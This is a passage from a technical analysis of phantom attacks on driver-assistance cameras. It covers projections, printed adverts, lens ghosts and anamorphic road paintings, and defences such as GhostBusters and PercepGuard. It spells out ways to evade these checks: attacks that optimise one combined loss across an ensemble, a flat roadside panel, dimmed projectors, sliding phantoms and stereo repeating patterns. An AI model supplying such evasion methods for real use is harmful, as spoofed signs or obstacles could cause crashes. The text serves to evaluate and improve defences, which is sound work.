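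The Ben-Gurion group did not report a separate test with unfamiliar projectors, so GhostBusters' TPR of 99.4% should be compared with PhaDe's result on familiar devices. The results from PhaDe and the Waseda group suggest that GhostBusters would also do worse with unfamiliar projectors, but they don't show how much worse.

### Which cues survive in other fakes

*bAdvertisement* (Nassi, Shams and colleagues, 2022) defines a phantom more broadly, as a two-dimensional representation of an object that deceives a driver-assistance system. This definition includes printed and painted images. In a still wider sense, phantoms include images that stray light forms inside a camera.

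The published tests of GhostBusters do not cover any of these fakes. The following table is therefore a deduction from how each cue works:

| Fake | Light | Surface | Context | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection on a wall | Useful, mainly at night | Useful on patterned walls | Depends on the place | Weak for signs |
| Print on the back of a vehicle | Lost by day | Mostly lost | Useful | Weak |
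| Image formed inside the lens | Partly useful | Weak if the image is bright | Depends on the place | Can be misleading |
| Painting on the road | Mostly lost | Weak | Weak | Useful at short range |

### Printed advertisements

Nassi, Shams and colleagues used a lottery advertisement whose winning numbers looked much like speed-limit signs. They changed a 35 to a 30 because the Mobileye 630 PRO does not recognise 35 km/h signs. They fixed the printed advertisement to the back of a car, as a stand-in for a bus, and followed it through a closed car park in another car fitted with the Mobileye device. The device displayed a 30 km/h limit.

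In a second demonstration, the device displayed a false speed limit of 50 km/h, a number already in the original advertisement. This required no tampering, so an ordinary lottery advertisement could cause the same mistake by accident.

The researchers also projected signs onto the leaves of a tree, and the device treated them as real. The leaves showing through the signs and the strange location would have been two strong clues for GhostBusters. The advertisement provides much less evidence that its sign is a phantom.

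The light cue disappears by day because the ink of a printed sign, like the paint on a real one, reflects a fixed share of the ambient light. At night, a retroreflective sign looks brighter in the headlights than an ordinary print. But GhostBusters was trained on projections, which are often brighter than real signs. If its light expert learned that unusually bright signs are phantoms, it could classify a dull print as real.

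The surface cue is mostly lost too, because an advertisement is smooth and evenly coloured, like a sign. Context is more useful, but with the camera from the earlier examples, the blank at 10 m covers an area about 2.3 m wide and 1.3 m high, which is most of the width of a bus. The context expert's input would show the edges of the bus and the road but little of the advertisement. The expert could learn that signs rarely appear on vehicles, but it might then reject the stop sign on a school bus.

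Depth helps little, because the printed sign moves with the vehicle, just as a real sign fixed to a wall moves with the wall.

The ablation study gives a rough idea of how well detection works when the light and surface cues fail. Context and depth together detected 72.5% of the projected phantoms at zero FPR. The full committee could do worse on prints, because their light and surface embeddings would resemble those of a real sign and could make the committee more likely to classify them as real.

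Nassi, Shams and colleagues propose a remedy that does not depend on appearance. Genuine signs would carry a QR code with their location and content, and cars would ignore signs without one. They also propose a shared database of signs that drivers' cars would keep up to date. The researchers note that an attacker could undermine both methods by faking the car's GPS position. Every real sign would also need a QR code before cars could safely ignore signs without one, and dirt or snow on a code could cause a false alarm. Neither method would help with phantom pedestrians.

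### Images formed inside the lens

When a bright light shines into a camera, some of it reflects between the glass surfaces of the lens and forms an extra image on the sensor, which photographers call a ghost. *GhostImage* (2020) shows that a projector aimed at a camera can give the ghost the shape of a stop sign, which YOLOv3 detected as a sign. In *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures*, Man and colleagues (2023) attacked three cameras with a low-cost projector, using both ghosts and the cameras' automatic exposure. Their success rate reached 100% at some distances.

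A ghost does not land on any surface in the scene, so the light model changes:

captured light = reflectance × ambient light + ghost

In the earlier wall, the bricks reflect 25% of the light and the mortar reflects 50%, so the mortar stays twice as bright as the bricks under a projector. With 40 units of ambient light and no projector, the camera receives 10 units from the bricks and 20 from the mortar. A ghost that adds 100 units to both raises these to 110 and 120, making the mortar only 9% brighter than the bricks. The surface expert would have a much fainter pattern to detect.

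The light cue still partly works because a ghost, like a projection, can only add light, so its black letters cannot be darker than the scene behind them.

In the depth expert, the ghost's motion could count as evidence that the sign is real. In a simple lens model, the ghost lies on a line through the light source and the centre of the image, at a fixed multiple of the source's distance from the centre. For the car in the parallax example, a projector 20 m ahead and 3 m to the side moves from 150 to 152.5 pixels from the centre between frames. If the ghost appears half as far from the centre on the opposite side, it moves from 75 to 76.3 pixels. A building 60 m away in the same part of the image moves only from 75 to 75.4. The ghost therefore moves about three times as fast as the building behind it, just as a real sign 20 m away would.

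The countermeasure by Man and colleagues looks for a ghost that overlaps the detected object, and uses consistency across space and time to remove false positives. In the worst case, the equal error rate was 5%, meaning that at one threshold the countermeasure missed 5% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless cases.

The check could run only when a bright light is in view. If it then ran on one real object in 50, at an FPR of 5% it would wrongly flag 0.1% of all real objects. That is still ten times the 0.01% that could already be too high when phantoms are rare. The check would run on more real objects at night, because headlights and street lamps also cause ghosts, some of which overlap real signs by chance.

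Thermal cameras might help expose a projected pedestrian, which gives off no body heat, but they have a related weakness. In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues found that heat radiation can create ghosts and false obstacles in thermal images, and can make a detector miss a real pedestrian.

### Paintings on the road

An anamorphic picture is distorted so that it looks three-dimensional from one viewpoint. In *PHANTOM*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) created flat anamorphic pictures on the road that object detectors mistake for vehicles. They adjusted the pictures using one detector, YOLOv2, and tested them on four others in CARLA, a driving simulator. Under the best conditions, more than 90% of the attacks succeeded.

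The simulated car drove at 20 to 50 mph. Shuvo and Hossain counted a frame as a success if the detector made the mistake with a confidence above 80%. They sampled 25 measurements for each metre of distance. Averaged over distances from 3 to 9 m, the success rates were:

| Conditions | Average success | Distance at which the peak began |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 71% | 8 m |
| Cloudy | 71% | 8 m |
| Rainy | 56% | 7 m |
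| Evening | 62% | 7 m |
| Night | 63% | 7 m |

The result also depended on the detector. Faster R-CNN made the mistake in 71% of cases, YOLOv5 and SSD in slightly more than half, and RetinaNet in 27%. Shuvo and Hossain attribute RetinaNet's lower rate to its generally weaker detection.

Shuvo and Hossain say that projected phantoms work only at night. In *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks Against Computer Vision Algorithms*, the Ben-Gurion group claims only that attacks with weak projectors are easier at night than by day. Paint has a clear advantage in daylight because it doesn't need a light source brighter than the sun. Paint also reflects light as other real surfaces do, so the light cue should largely disappear. This is a deduction, because Shuvo and Hossain did not test GhostBusters or any other authenticity check. Their simulator may make the attack look easier than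 it is, since real paint wears off and becomes shiny when wet.

The surface cue is weak as well. At 8 m, a stone 1 cm across in the asphalt is about 1.3 pixels wide, and much less than a pixel high because the road is at a shallow angle to the camera. Larger features, such as cracks and drain covers, could still show through the painting. Context helps little because vehicles are normal on a road.

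Depth is the most promising cue. If the camera is 1.5 m above the road and the painting depicts an object 0.75 m high at a distance of 8 m, the paint for the object's top is on the road 16 m away, whereas the top of a real object would be 8 m away. As the car from the parallax example moves forward between one frame and the next, the top of the real object shifts by 4.1 pixels and the painted top by only 2.0. The bottoms shift equally. The painted object therefore stretches more than a real one would as the car approaches, and the difference is large enough to measure between consecutive frames.

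The geometry also limits what a painting can depict. If the camera is at height H, the object appears to be h high and its base is at distance d, the painting extends along the road for:

length = d × h ÷ (H − h)

In the example, a painting of an object 0.75 m high must cover 8 m of road, and one of an object 1.2 m high must cover 32 m. As h approaches the height of the camera, the length grows without limit. A real object taller than the camera always extends above the horizon in the image, which a painting on a flat road cannot do. A check could therefore rule out a road painting when an adult or a van appears in the image, although the figure might still be a projection on a wall.

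GhostBusters does not explicitly use the horizon, and its depth expert learned from signs, not from vehicles on the road. It might therefore miss a painting even though the flow contains the evidence needed to detect it.

Reusing the detector's features would probably not solve this. Shuvo and Hossain found a correlation of about 0.97 between YOLOv5's features for an ordinary picture of a vehicle and those for its anamorphic version. They averaged each feature over the whole picture, which discards information about position and may exaggerate the similarity. Still, the result is consistent with detectors matching familiar shapes and textures.

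An authenticity check would have little time to run, because a car at 30 mph covers 8 m in 0.6 seconds, or 18 frames at 30 frames per second. In the simulated network of connected cars, a vehicle that mistook a painting for an obstacle also sent emergency messages to others within 300 m. With 120 vehicles, the worst-case age of their safety information rose from 170 to 321 ms. The check would have to finish before the car sent such a warning, or the car would need a way to withdraw it.

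Shuvo and Hossain argue that training on examples of the attack cannot cover every combination of size, distance and viewpoint. This is a serious problem for a network that uses single pictures, but less so for one that measures movement, because a painting on a flat road moves with the road, whatever it depicts.

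## Attackers who know about the check

Researchers designed the phantoms described so far to deceive object detectors, but not to pass an authenticity check. If carmakers installed GhostBusters, attackers would have a reason to study it and choose images, surfaces and locations that might get past it.

### White-box and adaptive attacks

*SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 papers on the security of self-driving software, calls an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the target system, including the design of its networks and the settings of its sensors. A grey-box attacker lacks some of this information, and a black-box attacker has no access to the system's internals. Two thirds of the attacks in the survey were white-box.

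An adaptive attack is designed to get around a particular defence, usually by breaking an assumption the defence depends on. A white-box attack is defined by what the attacker knows, so an attack can be one without the other. For example, an attacker who knows every detail of the object detector but ignores the authenticity check behind it is carrying out a white-box attack that is not adaptive.

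An attacker may come close to full knowledge even though carmakers do not publish their networks. Shen and colleagues list GhostBusters as open source, so an attacker could practise on a copy. An attacker could also buy the car and observe which phantoms make it brake.

White-box attacks work because small changes add up. The surface expert's colour crop has 128 × 128 × 3 = 49,152 values. Suppose that changing one value by a single brightness level shifts the expert's log-odds by only 0.0001. If the attacker changes every value by one level, each in the direction that favours "real", the total shift is 4.9. This would lower the estimated probability of a phantom from 99% to 42%, although a person would hardly notice the difference. The attacker finds the right directions by calculating the gradient, which gives the effect of each input value on the result.

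### The attacker's problem

An attacker on the road has to find one physical image that deceives two systems. The detector must report an object, and the committee must classify that object as real. Let p be the picture that the attacker sends to the projector or screen, with every value between 0 (off) and 1 (full power). Let T(p) be what the car's camera then records. The attacker needs a p for which:

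detector score of T(p) ≥ detection threshold

phantom score of T(p) < phantom threshold

0 ≤ p ≤ 1

These conditions have to hold long enough for the car to react, even as its distance, viewing angle and exposure change. T also depends on the surface and its surroundings, so the attacker chooses a location as well as a picture.

Gnanasambandam and colleagues studied the last condition for attacks that project light onto real objects. At each point on a surface, the projector can produce only a limited range of colours in the camera image. An attack is possible only if some combination of these colours forms an image that the network misclassifies. Their method changes the image to mislead the network, replaces any colour the projector can't produce with one it can, and repeats both steps. With a 3,600-lumen projector, they made a classifier label a real metal stop sign as a speed limit of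 30.

They also required the change to be small, so that people would not find the object suspicious, and concluded that an optical attack of this kind can't be completely unnoticeable. A split-second phantom does not need this restriction because it disappears before most people notice it, so its designer can use the projector's full range.

An attacker can satisfy the conditions in two ways. The first is imitation, making the phantom so similar to a real sign that every expert receives the same evidence it would get from a real one. The second is to exploit quirks of the networks with a pattern that looks wrong to a person but that the networks classify as real. The Ben-Gurion group offers a physical argument against imitation and a computer test against exploitation.

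### The test with eight attack methods

Nassi and colleagues attacked GhostBusters with eight white-box methods. The works they cite identify these as:

| Method | How it changes the picture |
|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | Changes every value by the same amount in one step |
| Basic iterative method | Repeats that step many times with smaller changes |
| Jacobian-based saliency map attack | Changes the few pixels with the most influence |
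| DeepFool | Looks for a short route across the boundary between two classes |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | Searches for the smallest change that gives the wrong answer |
| Elastic-net attack | Runs a similar search that favours changing few pixels |
| NewtonFool | Lowers the probability of the correct class step by step |
| Adversarial patch | Changes one region as much as necessary and leaves the rest alone |

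The group reports that the committee was more accurate under attack than any single expert, by more than 50% on average. If this means percentage points, the experts were right less than half the time on average, because the committee's accuracy cannot exceed 100%. A carmaker would need to know the actual scores, since the committee could have scored 60% against an expert's 5%, or 98% against 45%.

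The result also depends on what the attacks targeted. The group probably altered the input of one expert at a time, recorded how often that expert was wrong, and then measured how often the combiner was still right. The group writes that it attacked "the model", which could mean the whole committee, but its chart gives the accuracy of each expert "both alone and as part of the committee". An attack on the whole committee would give one committee result for each method, with no reason to divide it by expert.

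The attacks were almost certainly digital. All eight methods calculate changes to pixel values, and the group cites a software library of such attacks, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The group does not describe projecting the altered pictures and filming them again. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) also distinguishes gradient methods, which alter pixels after the camera has captured them, from phantoms, which are in the scene beforehand.

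If the group attacked one expert at a time, the combiner still received three correct embeddings, so the test shows only that the combiner tolerates one misled expert. The ablation study already suggested this, since removing context, surface or light from the full committee lowered the true positive rate (TPR) by less than one percentage point. The test is still useful because a misled expert is worse than a missing one, as the combiner learned to rely on it, but it does not measure what happens when an attacker targets all four experts together.

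If the attacks did target the whole committee, the result is much stronger evidence, because a digital attacker can darken pixels, repaint the surroundings and rewrite the optical-flow picture, none of which a projector can do freely. A committee that withstood a well-designed digital attack would probably withstand the weaker physical one too.

Shen and colleagues looked at eight driving defences and found that the designers of only three, including GhostBusters, had tested some form of adaptive attack. They describe the GhostBusters test as applying existing attacks to the defence model. By their definition, an adaptive attack should also challenge the assumptions behind the defence. One of the other two groups, which worked on lidar, designed its attacks to do this.

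### The physical argument and a flat panel

The group argues that when an attacker tries to imitate a real object, solving one problem creates another. Bricks and leaves distort a projection, so the attacker needs a smooth surface. Smooth surfaces are rare where road signs stand, so the context expert should detect that the sign is out of place. A flat surface also moves as one piece between frames, so the depth expert should detect no object in front of a background. If the sun or the car's headlights shine on the projection, the light expert should detect the wrong brightness.

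This works well for a pedestrian projected onto a garage door but less well for signs, which the group acknowledges are an exception for the depth expert.

An attacker could use a smooth, pale panel the size of a road sign, mounted on a post beside the road with buildings some distance behind it. The surface expert then receives no brick or leaf texture. The context expert receives the roadside with a blank in the middle, and any visible part of the post suggests that a sign belongs there. In the earlier parallax example, a real sign 20 m away shifted by 2.5 pixels between frames and the building behind it by 0.8. The panel also shifts by 2.5 pixels, so the depth expert receives the same movement as from a real sign. The smooth surface therefore helps the attacker against three experts and makes none of them harder to fool.

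The attacker still has to match the light of a real sign. A projector can be too bright as well as too weak, and an attacker who knows this can turn it down. At 40 lux of ambient light, adding 600 lux instead of 2,000 gives the phantom about the same contrast as a painted sign. An approaching car's headlights would still spoil the match. If the panel is a screen, the attacker has even more control, because the screen produces its own dark and bright areas.

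The ablation study in *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks Against Computer Vision Algorithms* gives only a rough idea of the consequences, because nobody has tested the committee against the panel. With context and light alone, and with the false positive rate (FPR) at zero, the committee caught 22.1% of ordinary phantoms. The full committee could do worse against the panel, because context would also favour "real", and the surface and depth embeddings would count as evidence for a real sign instead of merely being absent.

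To put up a panel, an attacker has to go to the scene and leave something behind, which removes the main advantages of a phantom. Someone prepared to do that could instead put up a painted fake sign, which the check would correctly classify as a physical object. Suitable panels that already exist are more worrying, such as an advertising screen at a bus stop or a poorly secured electronic speed-limit sign. A false limit on a hacked electronic sign appears exactly where a genuine one would, so a check of physical authenticity would not detect it.

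A large billboard is less favourable to the attacker. At 20 m, a board 6 m wide is 300 pixels across, while a 75 cm sign displayed on it is only about 38. The flow changes abruptly at the edge of the board rather than at the edge of the sign, and a depth expert could learn to flag that difference.

### How often four experts fail together

A committee provides good protection if its experts fail in different cases. Suppose an attack fools each of the four experts half the time. If the failures are independent, all four fail together in:

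0.5⁴ = 6.25% of cases

If the failures always coincide, the figure is 50%. A simple way to describe the range in between is to assume that the experts fail or succeed as a group in a share c of cases and act independently in the rest:

joint failure = c × 0.5 + (1 − c) × 0.5⁴

| Share of cases in which the experts fail or succeed as a group | All four fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.25% |
| 20% | 15% |
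| 50% | 28% |
| 100% | 50% |

Even a modest overlap more than doubles the risk. The rate can also be lower than 6.25%, even zero, if fooling one expert makes another harder to fool, which is in effect what the group argues on physical grounds. The flat panel is a counterexample, because one choice by the attacker affects surface, context and depth in the same direction.

The surface and light experts can also fail together because they receive crops of the same pixels. But sharing pixels can hinder the attacker too, since a change that misleads one expert might help the other detect the phantom. The attacker can avoid this conflict more easily because the light expert keeps only the largest of a pixel's three colour values. If a red pixel changes from (200, 20, 20) to (200, 60, 60), the surface expert's input changes but the light expert's stays at 200. A projector can make this change by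 adding green and blue light.

An average failure rate also understates the danger from an attacker who can test images in advance. If 6.25% of candidate images fool all four experts, an attacker with a copy of the check needs 16 candidates on average to find one that works. With 36 independent candidates, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9375³⁶, or about 90%. Failed candidates use only computing time, since the attacker takes only the successful image to the road.

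The attacker also does not have to fool every expert. A phantom passes once the combiner's score drops below the threshold, and a high threshold, chosen to avoid false alarms, makes this easier. In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.75, lowering a phantom's score from 0.80 to 0.74 would be enough.

### What happened to earlier defences

Security researchers had reasons to distrust such ensembles before GhostBusters existed. In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), Warren He and colleagues asked whether combining several weak defences could make a strong one. They studied two defences whose parts were designed to complement each other and a third that combined three unrelated detectors. An adaptive attacker defeated all three defences with small changes to the image.

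In the same year, Carlini and Wagner examined ten methods for detecting manipulated images in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They defeated all ten by writing a new objective for each attack that rewarded deceiving both the detection method and the classifier. Several of the methods relied on properties that appeared only in images made by the attacks their designers had tested, though the designers had thought every manipulated image shared them.

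Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen newer defences, some of them ensembles. Their designers knew about the earlier failures and had tried to test against adaptive attackers. The team still got around all thirteen, usually by working out which part of the defence mattered and designing a simple attack on it.

Ensembles are vulnerable because an attacker can combine their members into one objective:

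total loss = detector loss + w₁ × context loss + w₂ × surface loss + w₃ × light loss + w₄ × depth loss

The attacker gives each network a loss that is high when the network gives an answer the attacker does not want. The attacker then follows the gradient of the weighted sum of these losses to change the image, and raises the weight w of any expert that still flags it. Adding experts may force the attacker to change the image more, but it doesn't fundamentally change the calculation.

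More recent work on driving systems also gives little reason to trust a single defense. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, and the object detector YOLOv8 by altering pixels in pictures of stop signs and of the vehicle ahead. The strongest attack on OpenPilot made it misjudge the distance of vehicles less than 20 m away by an average of 34 m.

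Training on a mixture of attacked images reduced this error to 5.8 m. But in pictures with simple random noise, retraining raised the average error for vehicles 60 to 80 m away from 0.14 m to 43 m. Another method, which used an image generator to repair the pictures, reduced the short-range error to 5.0 m but took one to two seconds per image. Chen and colleagues conclude that no single defence protects against every attack.

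They tested pixel changes to real objects, not phantoms, and appear to have calculated the attacked images in advance. An adaptive attacker would calculate new ones for the retrained model, so these results may overstate how well the defences work. Because of the large error at long range, if the Ben-Gurion group retrained GhostBusters on adaptive phantoms, it would have to check that real signs at other distances still passed.

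### How far physical limits help

Unlike the attackers in the three older studies, a phantom attacker can't change pixels at will. This limit is the best reply to the general objection against ensembles. According to Shen and colleagues, a basic difficulty in attacking self-driving cars is finding a physical action that produces a successful change to the pixels. In GhostBusters, this is harder for some experts than for others.

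The context expert is the hardest to influence with light. At 20 m, the blank in the centre of its input hides an area about 4.5 m wide and 2.5 m high. A phantom sign of normal size fits entirely inside that area, so no part of it reaches this expert. The attacker can choose a better place or light up a much larger area around the sign, but cannot hide a helpful pattern in the sign itself.

The surface expert is more vulnerable, although distance limits the attacker. A 75 cm sign at 20 m covers about 38 × 38 pixels of the original frame, which the software enlarges to 128 × 128. The attacker therefore controls about 4,200 independent values instead of 49,152. Blur, camera noise and the projector's limited range reduce this control further. Very fine patterns, on which many digital attacks depend, would be lost.

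The group argues that attackers have little influence over the depth expert because they control the projected pixels but not the shape of the surface. That is true of a still picture, but a moving phantom can create a jump in the flow. A sign projected onto a wall 20 m away would match the gap of 1.7 pixels per frame in the parallax example if it slid across the wall at about 1 m/s, or only 50 cm in half a second. It might still differ from a real sign in some details, since the wall around it would move like a nearby surface, and nobody has tested whether the depth expert would classify it as real.

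Physical limits make the attacker's task harder by different amounts for each expert, and a well-chosen location removes some of these limits. The limits also vary with the type of phantom. A screen gives the attacker nearly full control of the pixels inside its frame, while a projector in daylight gives very little.

### Repeating patterns and stereo depth

A carmaker might respond by measuring depth with two cameras instead of two frames, but recent attacks show that stereo vision has weaknesses too.

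Stereo software compares two pictures that the cameras take at the same moment. For each pixel x in the left picture, it searches along the same row of the right picture for the best match. *DepthVanish* (2025) gives the usual formula:

d*(x) = the shift d with the lowest matching cost C(x, d)

The distance equals the focal length times the spacing of the cameras, divided by the shift. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 12 cm apart, an object 10 m away has a shift of 12 pixels. If its surface has a pattern that repeats every 4 pixels, shifts of 4, 8 and 16 pixels match almost as well. These correspond to distances of 30, 15 and 7.5 m, so a small disturbance could make the software choose a wrong distance.

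*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, September 2026) shows that simple repeating patterns can control how far away real obstacles appear to a stereo camera, without any adversarial machine learning. The patterns work because of how stereo cameras sample pixels and correct for their calibration. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they made an obstacle appear up to 20 m farther away or up to 12 m closer.

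The attack worked on two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks, a system that combines stereo with lidar, and a second commercial camera. In a real-world driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used self-driving framework. In simulation, the attack was feasible at up to 40 km/h. Existing defences did not stop it. Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose a new one that uses the similarity scores from the matching process to find and suppress inconsistent depths.

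A repeating pattern does not always distort the distance estimate. In *DepthVanish*, a patch with a repeating pattern at a true distance of 7 m gave an estimate of 7.1 m. Earlier attacks had spread repeating noise over the whole image, which is impractical on a road, and confining the pattern to a patch removed the effect. This supports the argument from physical limits, but such an argument can fail. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found a physical pattern that worked by exploiting a different part of the process.

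Attackers also benefit from knowing which network they are targeting. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) reports that patches optimised against one stereo network often failed on others. A carmaker that kept its networks secret would gain some protection from such attacks, but not from simple patterns that affect many systems.

Another attack, *DoubleStar* (2021), creates false depth by shining two strong lights at a stereo camera. The software matches the bright spot from one light with the spot from the other and reports a nearby obstacle that doesn't exist. Changing the distance between the lights changes the obstacle's apparent distance.

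None of these results carries over directly to GhostBusters, because optical flow compares pictures from one camera at different times. A sliding phantom can mislead optical flow, but it can't create a false stereo shift by sliding, because both cameras record it at the same instant. Stereo software searches a wide range of shifts, which gives it many chances to pick a wrong match, while the optical-flow method in GhostBusters estimates small movements near each pixel. A repeating pattern could still confuse the optical-flow method if it moved more than half its spacing between pictures. For example, if a pattern that repeats every 4 pixels moved 2.5 pixels, the method might report a movement of 1.5 pixels in the opposite direction.

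### Making a real sign look fake

An authenticity check also gives attackers a new target. Even if the detector finds a stop sign, an attacker can hide the sign by making the committee reject it, for example by projecting a brick pattern or excessive light onto it.

Making a real road sign look like a phantom is probably easier than making a phantom look real. The attacker doesn't have to hide the physical traces of projection, because those traces are what should trigger the check. GhostBusters' zero false positive rate was measured on road signs that nobody had tampered with, so it doesn't apply to this attack.

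If the car keeps a record of the signs it detects, the attacker would have to keep the pattern on the sign during the whole approach. Having the car slow gently for a flagged sign, instead of ignoring it, would also limit the danger.

### What a convincing test would contain

A convincing test would search for one picture that deceives both the detector and the whole committee at the threshold the car would use. The search would have to include every step from the camera to the final decision, including cropping, blanking and optical flow. Gradient methods handle some of these steps poorly, so the testers should also try a search that uses only the final score.

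Researchers could test the attack itself by removing its physical limits and letting it change every pixel. A solution exists, because a picture of a real sign in a normal place passes both the object detector and the phantom check. If the attack still can't find any solution, it is faulty, and its failure is not evidence that the defence works.

The testers would then project or display the best pictures and film them from a moving car. They should use locations that an attacker would choose, including a panel on a post, a screen at a bus stop and a plastered wall at sign height. The test should also include moving phantoms and pedestrians, as well as real signs with light projected onto them.

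The test should also record what the car does. Shen and colleagues found that only 7.4% of studies on camera-based object detection tested the effect on a complete driving system. When the team simulated attacks on stop-sign detection in 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, the results for the detector often contradicted those for the whole car.

To find out whether separate experts add security, the group would have to give a single network the same crops, surroundings and optical flow as the committee, and attack both with equal effort. The results should include the strongest attack at each location as well as the average. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 independent attempts without a success to show with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds less than 1% of the time.

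## Checks on how an object moves and fits the scene

GhostBusters judges an object from one or two frames, so an attacker only has to make the phantom look real in a few frames. Several newer checks use other evidence from the camera, such as the object's path across the image, its parts, its relations with other road users, or whether two networks agree about it. Most were designed to stop other attacks, so good results in their tests don't always apply to phantoms.

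### A wrong label and a nonexistent object

A detector can give a real object the wrong label (misclassification), for example when a pattern on the back of a car makes it report a person. It can also report an object where there is none (object creation), such as a pedestrian projected onto a road.

A label check compares an object with what the detector has learned about people, cars and signs. If a "person" keeps pace with traffic at 50 km/h, the label is probably wrong. But if an attacker projects a video of someone walking along a wall, the figure looks and moves like a person, and "person" is the best label available because the check usually has no class for "nothing there". The figure can therefore pass the label check but fail a check for a solid body.

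### Comparing an object's path with its label

Man, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, present PercepGuard, which checks whether an object's track suits its label. A track is the series of boxes that the car's software draws around the same object in successive frames. PercepGuard does not use the pixels inside the boxes. It works as follows:

1. For each frame, the tracker supplies the box as four numbers: the two coordinates of its centre, its height and its width.
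2. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one frame to the next, updates that memory: gᵢ = R(bᵢ, gᵢ₋₁). Here bᵢ is the new box, gᵢ₋₁ is the old memory and R is the function the network has learned.
3. The network calculates which class best fits the track so far.
4. Once the track has at least five frames, PercepGuard raises an alarm if that class differs from the detector's label.

Man and colleagues tested PercepGuard on BDD100K, a large collection of real driving videos, with five classes (bikes, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks). The network's label matched the correct one for 95% of normal objects, a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%. They then used simulated patches to make the detector label cars as people. When attackers did not try to evade PercepGuard, it detected at least 99.6% of the successful attacks.

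An adaptive attacker can also change the shape of the bounding box. Suppose two cars drive at 30 mph, one behind the other. The car in front barely moves in the image from the car behind. A pedestrian in front of a stationary car would also barely move in the image. If the attacker makes the front car's wide box narrow and upright, its track could look like a pedestrian's.

The car's own speed resolves this ambiguity, because a person cannot stay just ahead of a car doing 30 mph. Man and colleagues therefore added two more inputs, the car's velocity and the object's velocity relative to it. They tested this version on videos from the driving simulator Carla, with vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signs as the classes. The results against adaptive attackers were:

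| Data | What the attacker controls | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, boxes only | Patch of 20×20 pixels | 98.7% |
| BDD100K, boxes only | Patch of 60×60 pixels | 85.7% |
| BDD100K, boxes only | Over half the picture | 42.4% |
| Carla, with both velocities | Patch of 60×60 pixels | 99.4% |
| Carla, with both velocities | The same patch and the car's speed sensor | 85.3% |
| Carla, with both velocities | The same patch, the speed sensor and lidar | 72.7% |
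| Carla, with both velocities | Over half the picture | 96.9% |

The abstract reports a true positive rate of 99% and an FPR of 5% against adaptive attacks, but these figures come from different data. The 99% is the Carla result with both velocities, and the FPR on Carla was about 8% with or without the velocities. The 99.4% result also used a different data set and fewer classes than the 85.7% result, so the table does not show how much of the rise is due to the velocities.

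A network trained on Carla and tested on BDD100K wrongly flagged 17% of normal objects. Man and colleagues suggest training on plentiful simulated data and then adjusting the network with a smaller set of real videos.

### The tests with a monitor and a projector

For the road tests, Man and colleagues mounted a 40-inch monitor on the back of a pickup truck and followed it in a car with a dashcam. In other runs, a small projector on the following car's dashboard projected the attack images onto the truck. They drove in a car park by day and night, and on a campus street only at night, because sunlight overwhelmed both devices. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks, or 96%. With so few attacks, the true miss rate could be as high as about 15%.

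Some runs showed ordinary pictures of people and stop signs on a monitor, so they resemble phantom attacks. The detector accepted the people 63% of the time and the stop signs 40% of the time. Of the images the detector accepted, PercepGuard flagged all the stop signs and 83% of the people. The two misses happened when the vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a plausible speed for a pedestrian.

The optimised patches in these tests were equivalent to the smallest size in the simulations, 20×20 pixels. PercepGuard detected all of them, but it had also detected nearly all the patches of that size in simulation. Man and colleagues estimate that a 60×60 patch would need a 120-inch outdoor display costing about $40,000.

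These results depend on the picture being attached to a moving vehicle, because a stop sign that moves away from the car has an impossible track. A stop sign projected onto a roadside wall moves through the image as a real sign would. The sign in the parallax example is 75 cm wide, 20 m ahead and 3 m to the side, and the car is moving at 10 m/s. Over five frames, the sign's distance from the centre of the image grows from 150 to 161 pixels and its width from 37.5 to 40.2. A projection of the same size on a wall at the same place produces exactly the same boxes, so no network can tell the two apart from these numbers.

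A figure lying flat on the road produces a different track from a real object. In the earlier example of a painting that depicts an object 0.75 m high at 8 m, a real object's box would grow 20% taller over five frames, while the painted one's would grow 31% taller. But PercepGuard chooses among real classes, so it would raise an alarm only if the painted figure's track looked more like another class than the one the detector reported.

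Man and colleagues say that PercepGuard could potentially detect created objects, and cite the displayed stop signs as evidence. That claim is reasonable for a picture on a vehicle, but it doesn't extend to the projections and billboards in the Ben-Gurion experiments, which didn't move.

### Looking for an object's parts

*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) checks whether an object has the parts that its label implies. It uses pose estimation, which locates the parts of an object in an image, such as a person's head, elbows and knees.

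VOGUES matches the objects it has rebuilt from parts with those reported by the detector and tracker. It uses bipartite matching, which finds the best overall pairing between two lists while using each entry at most once. If the tracker reports three people but the parts form only two, one reported person is left unmatched. A recurrent network also checks that the parts behave consistently over time, which makes it harder to fool the tracker and the pose estimator together.

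Muller and colleagues report an average detection rate of 96.78% and a false positive rate of 3.29% in digital and physical tests. Adaptive attacks needed perturbations 30 times as strong as those in earlier attacks on object tracking.

VOGUES is useful against a patch that makes a car look like a person to the detector, because the car still has no elbows or knees, but a projected photograph of a person has both. VOGUES is designed so that attacks on the detector do not automatically affect the pose estimator. A phantom, however, is a good picture of the whole object and can deceive both without a separate attack. The thirtyfold increase in strength also has little bearing on phantoms, because they do not need a perturbation. A video of someone walking should also pass the check on how the parts move. These are deductions from the design, not results of a test with phantoms.

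### Reasoning over the whole scene

Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PhySense*, combine more kinds of evidence. Their check first uses a neural network to turn each two-dimensional detection into a box in three-dimensional space. From the positions of these boxes it calculates each object's velocity and acceleration. For a camera that records f frames per second, the acceleration along one axis is:

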